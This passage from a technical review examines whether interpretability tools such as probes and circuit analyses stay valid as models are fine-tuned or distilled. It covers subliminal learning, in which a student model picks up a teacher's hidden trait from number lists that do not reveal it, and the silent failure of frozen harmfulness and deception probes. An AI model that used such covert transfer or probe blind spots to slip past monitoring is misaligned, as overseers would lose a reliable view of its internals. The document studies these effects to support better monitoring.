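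Luo and colleagues explain the gap by two kinds of movement in the weights. The training text consistently pushes the model away from the deleted synonyms, so the relevant weights keep moving in one direction. With the optimizer used, each step is about as large as the learning rate $\eta$, and after $t$ steps a weight has moved by about $\eta t$. Other movements come from the random choice of training examples and partly cancel, so they grow only as $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of steps needed to move a distance $D$ is therefore roughly

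$$t_{\text{steady}} = \frac{D}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{random}} = \left(\frac{D}{\eta}\right)^2.$$

At a learning rate of 0.0001, a weight moves by 0.01 in about 100 steps in the first case and 10,000 in the second. Halving the learning rate doubles the first step count and quadruples the second.

The experiments fit this account. Across three values of the learning rate $\eta$, the time until behaviour changed scaled with $1/\eta$ and the time until representations changed with $1/\eta^2$. Luo and colleagues also tried removing the penalty on the deleted synonyms once the model considered them sufficiently unlikely. The representations deteriorated on the same schedule, so the continued penalty was not the cause. Pulling the weights back towards their original values delayed the deterioration and could prevent it.

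The pattern also appeared in an eight-layer model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned only on English. Before step 100, the model could no longer write French well, but its representations of French deteriorated only after that step. When the researchers reintroduced French before the representations deteriorated, the model relearned it almost immediately. Fine-tuning on one language of an English–Turkish pair gave similar results. The evidence from larger models is weaker. In two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the delay between losing the behavior and losing the representations appeared only in limited cases.

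Stable representations in this sense do not guarantee that a probe will stay accurate. Luo and colleagues' main measure compares two inputs within the same model. If fine-tuning moved both activations in the same way, they would stay similar to each other, but a probe fitted to the original model could misread both. Their results are therefore compatible with Duan's, because a frozen probe can become inaccurate early even if a new probe can still detect the property much later.

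A model's outputs are a poor guide to its representations. A model fine-tuned to stop writing poison recipes may still represent them much as it did before. Its developer therefore can't tell from the outputs alone whether the old harmfulness probe still works, or whether a new one would.

### What changes when the training text comes from a model

Duan's fine-tuning sets differed in subject, but the study did not compare human-written and model-written text on the same subjects. So the 45% failure rate is not evidence about synthetic text in particular, and an equally long round of training on human text might have done as much damage. It is also unclear how the losses would add up over several rounds.

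The closest evidence comes from the five-generation SAE experiment, where probes on all of an SAE's latents held up well. But the experimenters fitted new probes for each model and did not test whether a probe fitted to the original model's activations would still work on generation 5. Testing the original probes on each generation of both the synthetic line and the control would show whether they lose accuracy faster when models are trained on synthetic text, and by how much.

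Self-consuming training also narrows the text that a model learns from, so Luo and colleagues' results suggest that the model might stop writing about a rare subject before it loses its representation of that subject. However, Luo and colleagues narrowed the training text once and then kept it fixed, whereas the text in a self-consuming loop can narrow further with each generation. Their artificial language also had an exact boundary between allowed and deleted rules, while model-written text usually makes rare subjects rarer without removing them at once.

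*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a study by Farquhar and others in which probes still worked within their own domain after reinforcement learning, but deception probes got worse outside their domain. A developer who tests a probe only on the kind of data used to build it could miss this decline. The study doesn't isolate the effect of training on model-written text, because the rewards in reinforcement learning also push the model towards new behaviour.

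## Does a student model use the same circuits as its teacher?

A probe that still works on a later model shows that the information is still there, but the model may compute it or use it differently. If a student kept its teacher's circuits, researchers could reuse their circuit analyses of the teacher, but training on the teacher's outputs does not guarantee that the circuits carry over. In the pair of models that researchers have compared most closely, parts of some circuits reappear in the student while another circuit no longer works. This comparison is hard to interpret because the developers probably copied some of the teacher's weights into the student. Fine-tuning, by contrast, usually seems to keep a model's existing circuits.

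The studies in this section cover distillation and single rounds of fine-tuning. None follows a circuit through several generations of self-consuming training.

### Same answers, different mechanisms

In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a model completes sentences such as "After Mary and John reached the office, John handed the keys to". The next word should be "Mary". One possible circuit finds the name that occurs twice and picks the other one. A simpler circuit always picks the name that comes first. Both output "Mary" here, but if the sentence begins "After John and Mary reached the office", the simpler circuit wrongly outputs "John".

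Suppose a teacher uses the first circuit and gives the right name a probability of 95% and the other name 5%. A student that has learned the shortcut gives 95% to whichever name comes first. If only one training sentence in a hundred puts John first, the student matches the teacher exactly on the other 99. On the rare sentence, the distance between their output distributions is

$$0.95\,\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} + 0.05\,\ln\frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 2.65,$$

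but averaged over all hundred sentences it is less than 0.03. Training therefore pushes only weakly against the shortcut, and not at all if the rare order never occurs. Haskins and Adams, whose own comparison follows, cite work by Cindy Wu and others (2024) in which distilled students often relied on such misleading cues instead of the teacher's mechanism.

A student could match its teacher on every possible input and still work differently inside. Suppose two attention heads in the teacher each add 3 points to the score for "Mary", while a single head in the student adds 6. The outputs are identical, and only an intervention on the components reveals the difference. Switching off one of these heads halves the preference for "Mary" in the teacher and removes it in the student.

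### GPT-2 and its six-layer student

Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, compared GPT-2 with DistilGPT2, a smaller model that the AI company Hugging Face distilled from GPT-2. GPT-2 has 12 layers and 124 million parameters, while DistilGPT2 has 6 layers and 82 million parameters. Both have 12 attention heads per layer.

The main task was to continue a number sequence scattered through text, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." Haskins and Adams subtracted each model's score for the last number given from its score for the correct next number. The difference was 6.12 for GPT-2 and 3.75 for DistilGPT2.

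To find the circuit, the researchers replaced each component's activations with averages from prompts with scrambled numbers. They kept every component whose replacement reduced the score difference by at least 20%. With only this circuit intact, each model kept about 80% of its score difference. With the circuit switched off, both models scored the wrong number slightly higher than the correct one.

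Haskins and Adams then matched heads that attended to the text in similar ways. The table counts layers and heads from 0.

| Role of the head | GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 | Loss when switched off, GPT-2 | Loss when switched off, DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects repeated items | Layer 1, head 5 | None found | 28% | – |
| Detects the numbers | Layer 4, head 4 | Layer 2, head 4 | 33% | 88% |
| Carries the numbers to the last token | Layer 7, head 11 | Layer 3, head 11 | 42% | 73% |
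| Promotes the next number | Layer 9, head 1 | Layer 4, head 1 | 35% | 78% |

The researchers found similar changes in the MLP blocks. The student's block in layer 4 resembled the teacher's blocks in layers 9 and 10, which help compute the next number, so they concluded that the student had merged them. They found no counterpart for the teacher's block in layer 8, but the student lost nothing useful, because that block pushed the teacher, GPT-2, towards repeating the last number.

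Even a well-matched head can behave somewhat differently in the two models. The head that promotes the next number had the correct number among its five top-scoring tokens in 87% of examples in GPT-2 and 97% in DistilGPT2. But it also had the last number given in its top five in 59% of examples in GPT-2 and only 4% in DistilGPT2.

### How much more fragile is the student?

Haskins and Adams conclude that the student depends more heavily on fewer components and is therefore less robust. That seems right, but the percentages overstate the contrast because the student starts from a lower score. Switching off the head that carries the numbers lowers the score by about 2.7 points in the student and 2.5 in the teacher. The gap is wider for the head that detects the numbers (3.3 points against 2.0) and the one that promotes the next number (2.9 against 2.1).

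On average across all heads and MLP blocks, switching off one component reduced DistilGPT2's performance by 12.2% and GPT-2's by 3.1%. The drops were 16.9% for DistilBERT and 6.3% for its teacher BERT, and 2.2% for a 4-billion-parameter Llama student and 0.8% for its 8-billion-parameter teacher.

Each student has half as many layers, and therefore components, as its teacher. If the total performance drop stayed the same, the average drop per component would double, but the measured averages are about 2.6 to 4 times as high. In the Llama pair, the published percentages imply that 12 of the student's 528 components each account for a performance drop of more than 10% on the number task, compared with 10 of the teacher's 1,056. The number of important components therefore hardly changed, although several of the student's account for drops far larger than 10%.

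### A score for how well two models align

Comparing circuits by hand takes a long time, so Haskins and Adams propose an automatic score. It pairs every teacher component with the student component whose activations are most similar, and averages over the set of pairs $M$:

$$A = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(c_T,\,c_S)\in M} S(c_T,c_S)\,\big(1-|I_T(c_T)-I_S(c_S)|\big).$$

Here $S$ is the similarity of the two components' activations, and $I$ is a component's importance, meaning the loss from switching it off divided by the largest such loss in that model.

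The score fell as expected when Haskins and Adams added noise to the student's activations. But a high score does not show that a circuit still works. The pair GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 scores 0.95 on the number task and 0.92 on IOI, even though DistilGPT2 cannot do IOI. DistilGPT2's average score difference on IOI is −0.29, compared with 3.26 for GPT-2.

This is probably because most components matter little for any one task. GPT-2 has 156 components, counting both attention heads and MLP blocks. If ten of them differ in importance by 0.5 from their matches in the other model, and the rest agree, the average falls by at most about 0.03. The score also depends on how the components are matched and how importance is scaled. Across nine variants of the method, it ranged from 0.81 to 0.95 for this pair on the number task, although the three model pairs always ranked in the same order.

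### One circuit fails and another seems to move

In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) studied the same two models on IOI and a second task. GPT-2 chose the right name in 94.8% of 1,000 IOI prompts, and DistilGPT2 in 35.2%. Guessing between the two names would give 50%, so the student is systematically wrong. They suggest, but did not test, that the student may favour the name that occurs more often. That would be a shortcut of the kind described above, though it fails on this task.

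The teacher's circuit for IOI has 26 heads and ends with "name mover" heads, which attend to the correct name and raise its score. Faumi and Sumanathilaka found no head in the student that did this. No student layer contributed more than 0.017 points to the correct answer, compared with 2.74 for layer 9 of GPT-2.

The other task uses sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 41. Here the student did nearly as well as its teacher. It gave later years a total probability of 0.750, or 88% of the teacher's 0.855, and its accuracy was 87.3%, compared with the teacher's 94.0%.

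Layer 9 contributes most to this comparison in GPT-2, and layer 4 contributes most in DistilGPT2. The attention pattern of head 1 in the student's layer 4 had an average correlation of 0.945 with that of head 1 in the teacher's layer 9. In the table above, these two heads also promote the next number. Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that the student compressed the circuit and moved it into its remaining layers. They suggest that circuits survive distillation if they fit within the student's depth, but say that testing this would require more circuits and more pairs of models. They also did not verify the full chain of connections in the student's greater-than circuit.

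### The student may have started with copied circuits

A simpler explanation is that the developers copied the comparison head there before distillation began. Hugging Face's *Distil* (2019), the documentation for the training code, explains that DistilBERT started from the weights of a few BERT layers and that DistilGPT2 used the same method. *A Short Study on Compressing Decoder-Based Language Models* (Li, El Mesbahi and colleagues, 2021) lists the BERT layers as 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11, but gives no list for DistilGPT2. Faumi and Sumanathilaka write only that DistilGPT2 started from every other layer of GPT-2.

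The circuit results suggest that the list was the same. If so, the student's layers 2, 3 and 4 started as the teacher's layers 4, 7 and 9, which is where Haskins and Adams found all three matched pairs of heads. The head numbers also match. The head and the MLP block that they could not find in the student come from the teacher's layers 1 and 8, which are not on the list. So the comparison head from the teacher's layer 9 was probably already in the student's layer 4 when distillation began, and distillation kept it.

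Faumi and Sumanathilaka found that head 5 in layer 1 helps with the greater-than task in both models. This result doesn't fit, because the student's layer 1 would have come from the teacher's layer 2.

Copied weights would also change the explanation for the IOI failure. Faumi and Sumanathilaka treat the 19 heads in the teacher's layers 6 to 11 as absent from the student. But if the list is right, the student started with 15 of the circuit's 26 heads, including three of the five name movers. Either the circuit could not work without the missing heads, or training overwrote the copied ones.

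They also looked for the teacher's early heads at the same layer and head numbers in the student, so they may have tested the wrong heads. For example, they tested head 11 in the student's layer 4 as a previous-token head, but Haskins and Adams found that role in head 11 of layer 2. The failure on IOI is real, but the small effects of the heads they tested are weak evidence about its cause.

Layer numbers are just as misleading for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). When Faumi and Sumanathilaka applied a GPT-2 SAE to layer 5 of both models, the average correlation between the two models' values for the same latent was 0.09. It was 0.53 when they compared the student's layer 5 with the teacher's layer 11.

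### What teacher outputs can and cannot explain

Besides the copied weights, several other differences make it hard to isolate the effect of the teacher's outputs. DistilGPT2 has half as many layers as its teacher. It learned from the teacher's full probabilities rather than sampled text, and it also trained to predict its training corpus directly. Hugging Face's example command for training DistilBERT includes a term that trains the student's hidden states to point in the same direction as the teacher's. If DistilGPT2's training included this term, it also learned from the teacher's hidden states.

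Li and colleagues trained a model that could serve as a control by copying six of GPT-2's layers and continuing ordinary training on web text without a teacher. Their model reached a perplexity of 44.5 on a standard test, compared with 45.3 for DistilGPT2. After further fine-tuning, DistilGPT2 was slightly better, at 21.1 compared with 22.3. If the model trained without a teacher also failed at IOI, the teacher's outputs could not be the cause, but neither circuit study made this comparison. The choice of which layers to copy may also matter. Wang, Weissweiler and colleagues found in *How to Distill your BERT* that it significantly affects a student's performance when distillation targets a single task.

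In the self-consuming loop studied by Gupte and colleagues, each model has as many layers as its predecessor and inherits all of its weights, so a circuit can't fail because the new model has too few layers. Results from DistilGPT2 are therefore weak evidence about that loop, and fine-tuning is a closer comparison.

### Fine-tuning usually reuses existing circuits

In 2024, Prakash and others studied entity tracking, which means keeping track of what is where, such as which box contains the keys. They compared a Llama model with versions that had improved at this task after fine-tuning on other material, including arithmetic. *Circuit Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2025) summarises the result as showing that arithmetic training strengthened the circuit the original model already used. The heads that locate the right box and fetch its contents had become more precise.

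The same year, Jain and others reached a similar conclusion with small models and artificial tasks. Fine-tuning typically added a thin "wrapper" on top of existing abilities and rarely removed them. Even abilities that seemed lost came back after a little more training.

Haskins and Adams summarise a later test by Xu Wang and others (2025), in which fine-tuning mostly kept the same components but changed the connections between them. A circuit diagram made before fine-tuning could therefore include the right components but show the wrong connections.

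Wadhwa and colleagues trained students with 1 and 3 billion parameters on the answers of a Llama 3 teacher with 8 billion. Before training, they identified an entity-tracking circuit in each student. To test how much of the ability each circuit carried, they measured accuracy with the activations of all other heads replaced by averages. Training all of the 1B student's weights raised the full model's accuracy from 0.68 to 0.75, but the circuit's accuracy only from 0.65 to 0.66. The 3B student's accuracy rose from 0.72 to 0.78, and its circuit's from 0.70 to 0.71.

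The old circuit still worked, but most of the improvement depended on other heads, which a researcher who examined only that circuit would have missed. Training on the teacher's probabilities instead gave almost the same results, which suggests that the extra information in them did little to change which parts of the student do the task.

### Training a student to copy the mechanism

Wadhwa and colleagues then tried to transfer the teacher's mechanism directly, using a method they call circuit distillation. It requires a known circuit, access to the teacher's activations, and a student that already has a weak version of the ability.

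They first pair each circuit head in the student with one in the teacher, based on each model's accuracy after they switch the head off. They define a head's effect as the student's normal accuracy minus this remaining accuracy, even for teacher heads. The student's normal accuracy cancels when they compare two heads, so the rule pairs heads whose removal leaves the two models about equally accurate. This match is crude because removing heads that do different things can reduce accuracy to the same level.

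Training then rewards paired heads for treating the same inputs as similar. For a batch of prompts, let $K$ and $L$ be tables of how similar the student head's and the teacher head's activations are for every pair of prompts, after centring. The measure is centred kernel alignment,

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KL)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(K^2)\,\mathrm{tr}(L^2)}},$$

which is 1 if the two tables have the same pattern. The full objective is

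$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{\text{pairs}} (1-\mathrm{CKA}),$$

where the first term rewards giving the teacher's answers and $\lambda = 0.5$. Training changes only the circuit heads, about 11% to 15% of the student's heads.

The second task tested theory of mind, which here means inferring what a character in a story believes. The table shows the 3B student's accuracies.

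| Training | Entity tracking | Entity tracking, circuit only | Theory of mind | Theory of mind, circuit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Teacher's answers, all weights | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Teacher's answers, circuit heads only | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Answers and randomly paired heads | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Answers and whole layers | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
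| Answers and matched heads | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Teacher | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Matching heads worked best, and random pairs made the student worse than before training, so the pairing rule, though crude, evidently captured something useful. But on theory of mind, the 3B student's advantage over whole-layer matching was small enough that it could be due to chance ($p = 0.19$). The significance tests compare trained models on the same questions, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if someone repeated the training.

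Wadhwa and colleagues examined the 1B student's heads on new entity-tracking prompts, because better accuracy alone would not show that the student had adopted the teacher's mechanism. Training on answers alone raised the average CKA of the paired heads only from 0.37 to 0.41, while circuit distillation raised it to 0.71. The larger increase is unsurprising, since CKA was part of circuit distillation's training objective.

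Two other measures are more convincing because training did not target them directly. In the three pairs most involved in fetching a box's contents, the student's heads placed 37% of their attention on the correct object before training. This rose to 44% after training on the teacher's answers alone and to 56% after circuit distillation. The rank correlation between the causal importance of the student's heads and that of the matching teacher heads rose from 0.18 to 0.27 with answers alone and to 0.55 with circuit distillation. So the teacher's answers did little to make the student's circuit resemble the teacher's, and even direct training on the components produced only a partial match.

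Even a perfect CKA would not make the teacher's probes work on the student, because CKA, like the distance-based measure mentioned earlier, ignores rotation.

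## Does a student inherit its teacher's internal directions?

Training on a teacher's answers may do little to pass on its circuits, but it can sometimes move the student's activations in the same direction that a prompt or an added vector moved the teacher's. The evidence comes from subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait of its teacher from text unrelated to that trait.

All of these experiments involve a single round of distillation, most of them with LoRA. None is a self-consuming loop.

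### A preference passed on through lists of numbers

Cloud and others (2025) gave a language model a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before each conversation) telling it to love owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a copy of the same model on the rest, without the owl prompt. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal more often than before. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and others found this effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B. The effect mostly did not appear when teacher and student were different models.

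In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 10,000 number lists and a teacher that favoured cats. The table shows how often students named the cat when asked for a favourite animal.

| Teacher | Student | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | 8.2% | 4.5% |
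| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | OLMo-3-7B | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 1.2% |

The first row averages six runs that varied a lot (the 95% confidence interval is 49% to 86%), but it clearly differs from the other rows.

When a teacher model passes a love of cats to a student through lists of numbers, the signal seems to depend largely on accidental features of the weights, which two copies of a model share but two separately trained models do not. The signal could instead depend on associations that many models learn. For example, the teacher might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested this possibility in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the noisy model as both teacher and student. If the signal depended on learned associations,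 the noise should blur them and weaken the transfer. The transfer instead became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B. Because Hadley and Gultepe tried only one version of the noise test, they don't claim to have proved that the signal depends on accidental features.

### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and others explain the effect with a theorem about one small gradient step. It is easiest to follow for squared error.

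Let teacher and student both start with weights $\theta_0$, and let a little training change the teacher's weights by $\delta_T$. For a small change, the teacher's outputs on the student's training prompts change by about $J\delta_T$, where the matrix $J$ records how strongly each output responds to each weight. The student now takes one gradient step, with learning rate $\eta$, towards the teacher's outputs. Because it has the same starting weights, it also has the same $J$, and its step is

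$$\delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\, \delta_T .$$

To see whether the two changes point the same way, take their inner product:

$$\delta_T^\top \delta_S = \eta\, \lVert J\delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0 .$$

The student can't move away from the teacher. If the teacher's change affects its outputs on these prompts at all, the student moves at least slightly towards it. Now suppose the teacher's change was itself a gradient step on some loss $L$, such as a loss that rewards naming owls, so that $\delta_T = -\epsilon \nabla L$. The student's step then changes that loss by about

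$$\nabla L^\top \delta_S = -\frac{\eta}{\epsilon}\,\lVert J\delta_T\rVert^2 \le 0 .$$

Training on numbers therefore lowers the owl loss, although the data contains no mention of owls. If the student starts from different weights, a different matrix replaces the first $J$, and the inner product can be positive or negative.

The theorem guarantees only that the student's change and the teacher's don't point in opposite directions, so the two can still differ widely. Suppose the teacher moves equally along two directions in weight space, but the outputs respond three times as strongly to the first as to the second. Then $J^\top J$ multiplies the first by 9 and the second by 1, and the student's step points 39 degrees away from the teacher's change. Further training can correct this if the data are good enough, but the second direction affects the outputs so weakly that sampling noise easily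 hides it. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) models the student's task as reconstructing the teacher's change from such noisy data. After a single training step, correcting for the unequal sensitivity brought the recovered direction substantially closer to the teacher's.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies only when the student's gradient is taken at the shared starting weights, which is strictly true only for the first step, and when the teacher was produced by a small change to those weights. In most of the language-model experiments, the teacher is given a prompt and its weights don't change, so $\delta_T$ is zero and the theorem does not apply as it stands. However, the same algebra works for activations. If the prompt acts roughly like a vector $v$ added to the activations, the student's gradient pushes its own activations along $J_h^\top J_h v$, where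 $J_h$ describes how the outputs respond to the activations. This push has a non-negative inner product with $v$. Blank and colleagues found a small but consistent component of this kind in real gradients.

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) checked whether the alignment lasts beyond the first step. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and gave it three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They then trained a student with the same starting weights to match only those three outputs, using only images of random noise. Averaged over 100 runs, the student recognised 55% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing.

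The student's gradient pointed towards better digit recognition on 78% of steps, and although the average cosine was only 0.0075, this was enough for the student to learn the task. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of the gradient that improved digit recognition wherever it appeared, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the three extra outputs as well as before. In a similar experiment in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), students reached 75% accuracy when they shared the teacher's starting weights and 9.5% when they didn't.

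Shared starting weights are not always enough for transfer either. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) is mainly about quantum models but also tests ordinary networks. Zhang and Chen trained a teacher network on digits and clothing, then taught it to confuse trousers with sandals. Students started from the same weights as the teacher but learned only from its ordinary outputs on digits. In a narrow network, the students confused the two items 41% as often as the teacher, with wide variation. In two convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, they almost never did, because the hidden change had left almost no trace in the outputs they learned from. Transfer was strong with richer outputs, but it weakened once the teacher had moved too far from the starting weights.

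### The student's shift, layer by layer

So far the argument concerns weights and behaviour, while a probe or a sparse autoencoder reads activations. Hadley and Gultepe looked there directly. For each of 55 animals, they recorded the model's activation just as it began to answer "Tell me about" that animal, and subtracted the average over all the animals:

$$v_{\text{cat}} = h_\ell(\text{cat}) - \frac{1}{55}\sum_{a} h_\ell(a).$$

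This is a steering vector, meaning that adding it to the model's activations pushes the model towards the topic. They added it at layer 14 in Gemma 2B and layer 21 in Llama 3.1 8B while the model wrote number lists. They also made a second set of lists with an ordinary cat-loving system prompt. After training a student on each set, they ran student and original model on the same neutral number lists and computed

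$$\rho_\ell = \cos\big(\overline{\Delta h_\ell},\, v_{\text{cat}}\big),$$

where $\overline{\Delta h_\ell}$ is the average difference between the student's activations and the original model's at layer $\ell$.

For the students of the steered teachers, the similarity had a single sharp peak at the layer where Hadley and Gultepe had added the vector to the teacher, which was layer 14 in Gemma and layer 21 in Llama. The number lists had therefore carried information about the layer of the intervention as well as its topic. Hadley and Gultepe plot the values by layer but do not list them. The students of the prompted teachers had acquired the preference at least as strongly, but they showed no peak, only a slight similarity shortly before the output.

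Hadley and Gultepe found the same split in a second test, where they froze the student and trained only one vector, added at the same layer as before. The vector transferred the preference even better than LoRA did when trained on lists from steered teachers, but did not transfer it reliably when trained on lists from prompted teachers.

### Do students of prompted teachers learn a direction?

Blank and colleagues conclude that a student does inherit its teacher's internal directions. Their teacher vector is the average shift that the cat prompt causes in the model's activations on number prompts, just before the answer begins. Their student vector is the shift that training causes at the same position. During training, the cosine between the two vectors rose well above the value for a control student trained on an unprompted model's numbers, which stayed at about 0.1. Because some of the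 similarity could come from training on numbers in general, Blank and colleagues also subtracted what the vectors for different traits had in common. Each student still matched its own teacher, and its cosines with other teachers were typically near zero.

They also intervened on these directions. Undoing the student's movement along its own vector removed more than half of the preference it had acquired. Deleting the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote its lists prevented nearly all of the transfer.

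The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they define the teacher's direction differently. Hadley and Gultepe use a general direction for cats, taken from text about cats. Blank and colleagues use the change the prompt causes in the model while it writes numbers, which could be quite a different direction. A student could move along the second without moving much along the first. But this difference doesn't explain why a single trained vector failed on prompted data in one paper while a single vector accounted for most of the effect in the other. The models, layers and token positions all differ, and neither team tested the other's vector on its own students.

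When Blank and colleagues steered the teacher instead of prompting it, the cosine at the steered layer exceeded 0.5 for every vector, including random ones. When they trained all the student's weights instead of using LoRA, it was above 0.3. These similarities are strong for vectors with thousands of dimensions, but they allow angles of up to 60 and 73 degrees, so the teacher's vector is only a rough approximation of the student's.

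A student can also acquire a related trait more strongly than its teacher's own. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) trained students on numbers from teachers whose favourite was one of 30 cities, animals or colours. In 75% of cases, the student's preference for at least one other candidate rose more than its preference for the teacher's favourite. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise its student's preference for green more than for emerald. The teacher's favourite still gained the most far more often than the 1 in 30 expected by chance. Adding the prompted teacher's vector to an untrained student predicted the pattern of gains moderately well, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.81.

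### Transfer between models with different starting weights

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) challenge the view that transfer requires shared weights. They worked mainly with variants of Pythia-160M that differ in their random starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. Some released variants that were supposed to have different starting weights had the same ones, so the team retrained two of them. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, trained students on numbers the teachers generated under many settings, and counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than every control student.

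| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
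| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row is far above chance. In the fourth row, 5,010 students beat every control. When Tang and colleagues shuffled the labels at random, the count stayed below 586 in 95% of the shuffles. The transfer is real but usually small. Some of the strongest cross-model results in Pythia also came after long training that made the student worse at predicting ordinary text.

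These results refute the claim that transfer requires shared weights, but they don't contradict the theorem, which describes only one situation in which transfer should happen. The results are also compatible with the failures that Blank and colleagues report, because a gain of a point or two would be hard to notice among the differences in the first table, which range from −3.7 to +0.7 points.

Tang and colleagues' setting differs from earlier ones in ways that make transfer easier to detect and perhaps more likely to occur. They used base models and measured the probability of the animal as the next word, which can reveal a change too small to alter most answers. Their teachers may also have encoded more of the signal in how often each number appeared. To test this, the team replaced every number in the lists with an independent draw from the distribution of the teacher's first numbers.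 Students trained on the new lists showed 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. In earlier studies of larger chat models, shuffling a teacher's numbers removed most of the effect. Number frequencies are a plausible route between unrelated models because any model can learn them, whatever its weights. But these percentages come from students built on the teacher's own model, and it is unclear why the same frequencies would favour the same animal in two unrelated models.

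In another set of experiments, the student wrote ordinary text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Here the teacher can transmit it directly, by giving the word "bear" a higher probability where the text never mentions bears. In a variant that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, almost nothing passed from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M once the team removed the animal names from the comparison.

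A shared preference is much less useful to an interpretability tool than a shared direction. The cross-model results concern word probabilities, not activations. As explained earlier, two models with different starting weights have unrelated coordinates, so a student that learns a preference for bears from such a teacher presumably represents that preference along its own direction.

### What this means for old probes

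If teacher and student start from the same weights, a direction found in the teacher is worth testing in the student, because training on the teacher's outputs can move the student along it. But it isn't safe to use the direction untested, because Duan's frozen probes often lost accuracy after one round of LoRA fine-tuning, and a student can move along one of its teacher's directions while others rotate.

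None of the studies cited here fitted a probe to the teacher and then used it as a classifier on a student that had learned subliminally. The closest is *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles text and images, on number lists from prompted teachers. The study had found directions in the original model that separate images of a trait, such as cats, from images of similar things. The teacher was the same model with a prompt, so its weights have the same directions. In 53 of 56 students, the representations of unrelated images had shifted along the direction towards the trait. The average shift was 5.4% of the distance between the two groups of images for animals and colours, and 24% for four patterns such as stripes.

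If a student inherited a similar shift towards harmfulness, the frozen harmfulness probe from the earlier worked example would raise more false alarms. A shift of 5.4% would increase the share of harmless prompts flagged from 16% to 19%, and a shift of 24% would increase it to 30%. The user might mistake the change in the student for a change in the prompts.

Amjith and colleagues found that the shift was about equally large whether the teacher's prompt expressed love or hatred of the trait, so it doesn't indicate the teacher's attitude either. A teacher told to detest poison recipes might therefore push its students towards the topic of poison, though nobody has tested that.

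Reading the training text would probably not have warned the developer. When Cloud and others used other models to judge the number lists, they could not identify the trait. Hadley and Gultepe ran the original model on lists from steered teachers and found no trace of the animal in its activations. They did find a trace in the gradients, clear in Gemma and weaker in Llama, but only for steered teachers and only because they knew which direction to look for. Examining the student's weights seems more promising. Amjith and colleagues translated the change in each student's weights into the words it favours and identified the trait of nearly every student, without using the training text.

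How far this applies to repeated training depends on which weights each round starts from. In the loop that Gupte and colleagues ran, each student starts with exactly the weights of the model that wrote its training text. The theorem therefore predicts no pull in any particular direction, and any change comes from sampling error and the training procedure. If a developer restarts from the original model and trains it on a descendant's text, the theorem predicts a pull towards the descendant. There should also be a pull if the model writes the text under a system prompt that the developer leaves out of training.

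A direct test would fit a probe to the teacher and apply it to two students, one trained on numbers from the biased teacher and one on numbers from an unbiased model. It would also have to vary the system prompt, because a probe tested without the prompt used in training could miss the inherited shift. When Nief and colleagues trained students to prefer wolves under Qwen's default system prompt, the students mentioned wolves in up to 50% of their answers under that prompt but in about 13% with no system prompt. For students trained to prefer cats or eagles, most of the effect came from LoRA's changes at the word "Qwen" in the prompt.

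## Can an old tool be carried to a new model, and how would one know that it works?

Developers can often transfer an old tool to a new model if they can run the same prompts through both models. Recent experiments have even transferred probes and steering vectors between models from different companies. Detecting a failed transfer is harder, because a badly transferred probe still returns scores, and tools that have learned very little can do well on some popular tests.

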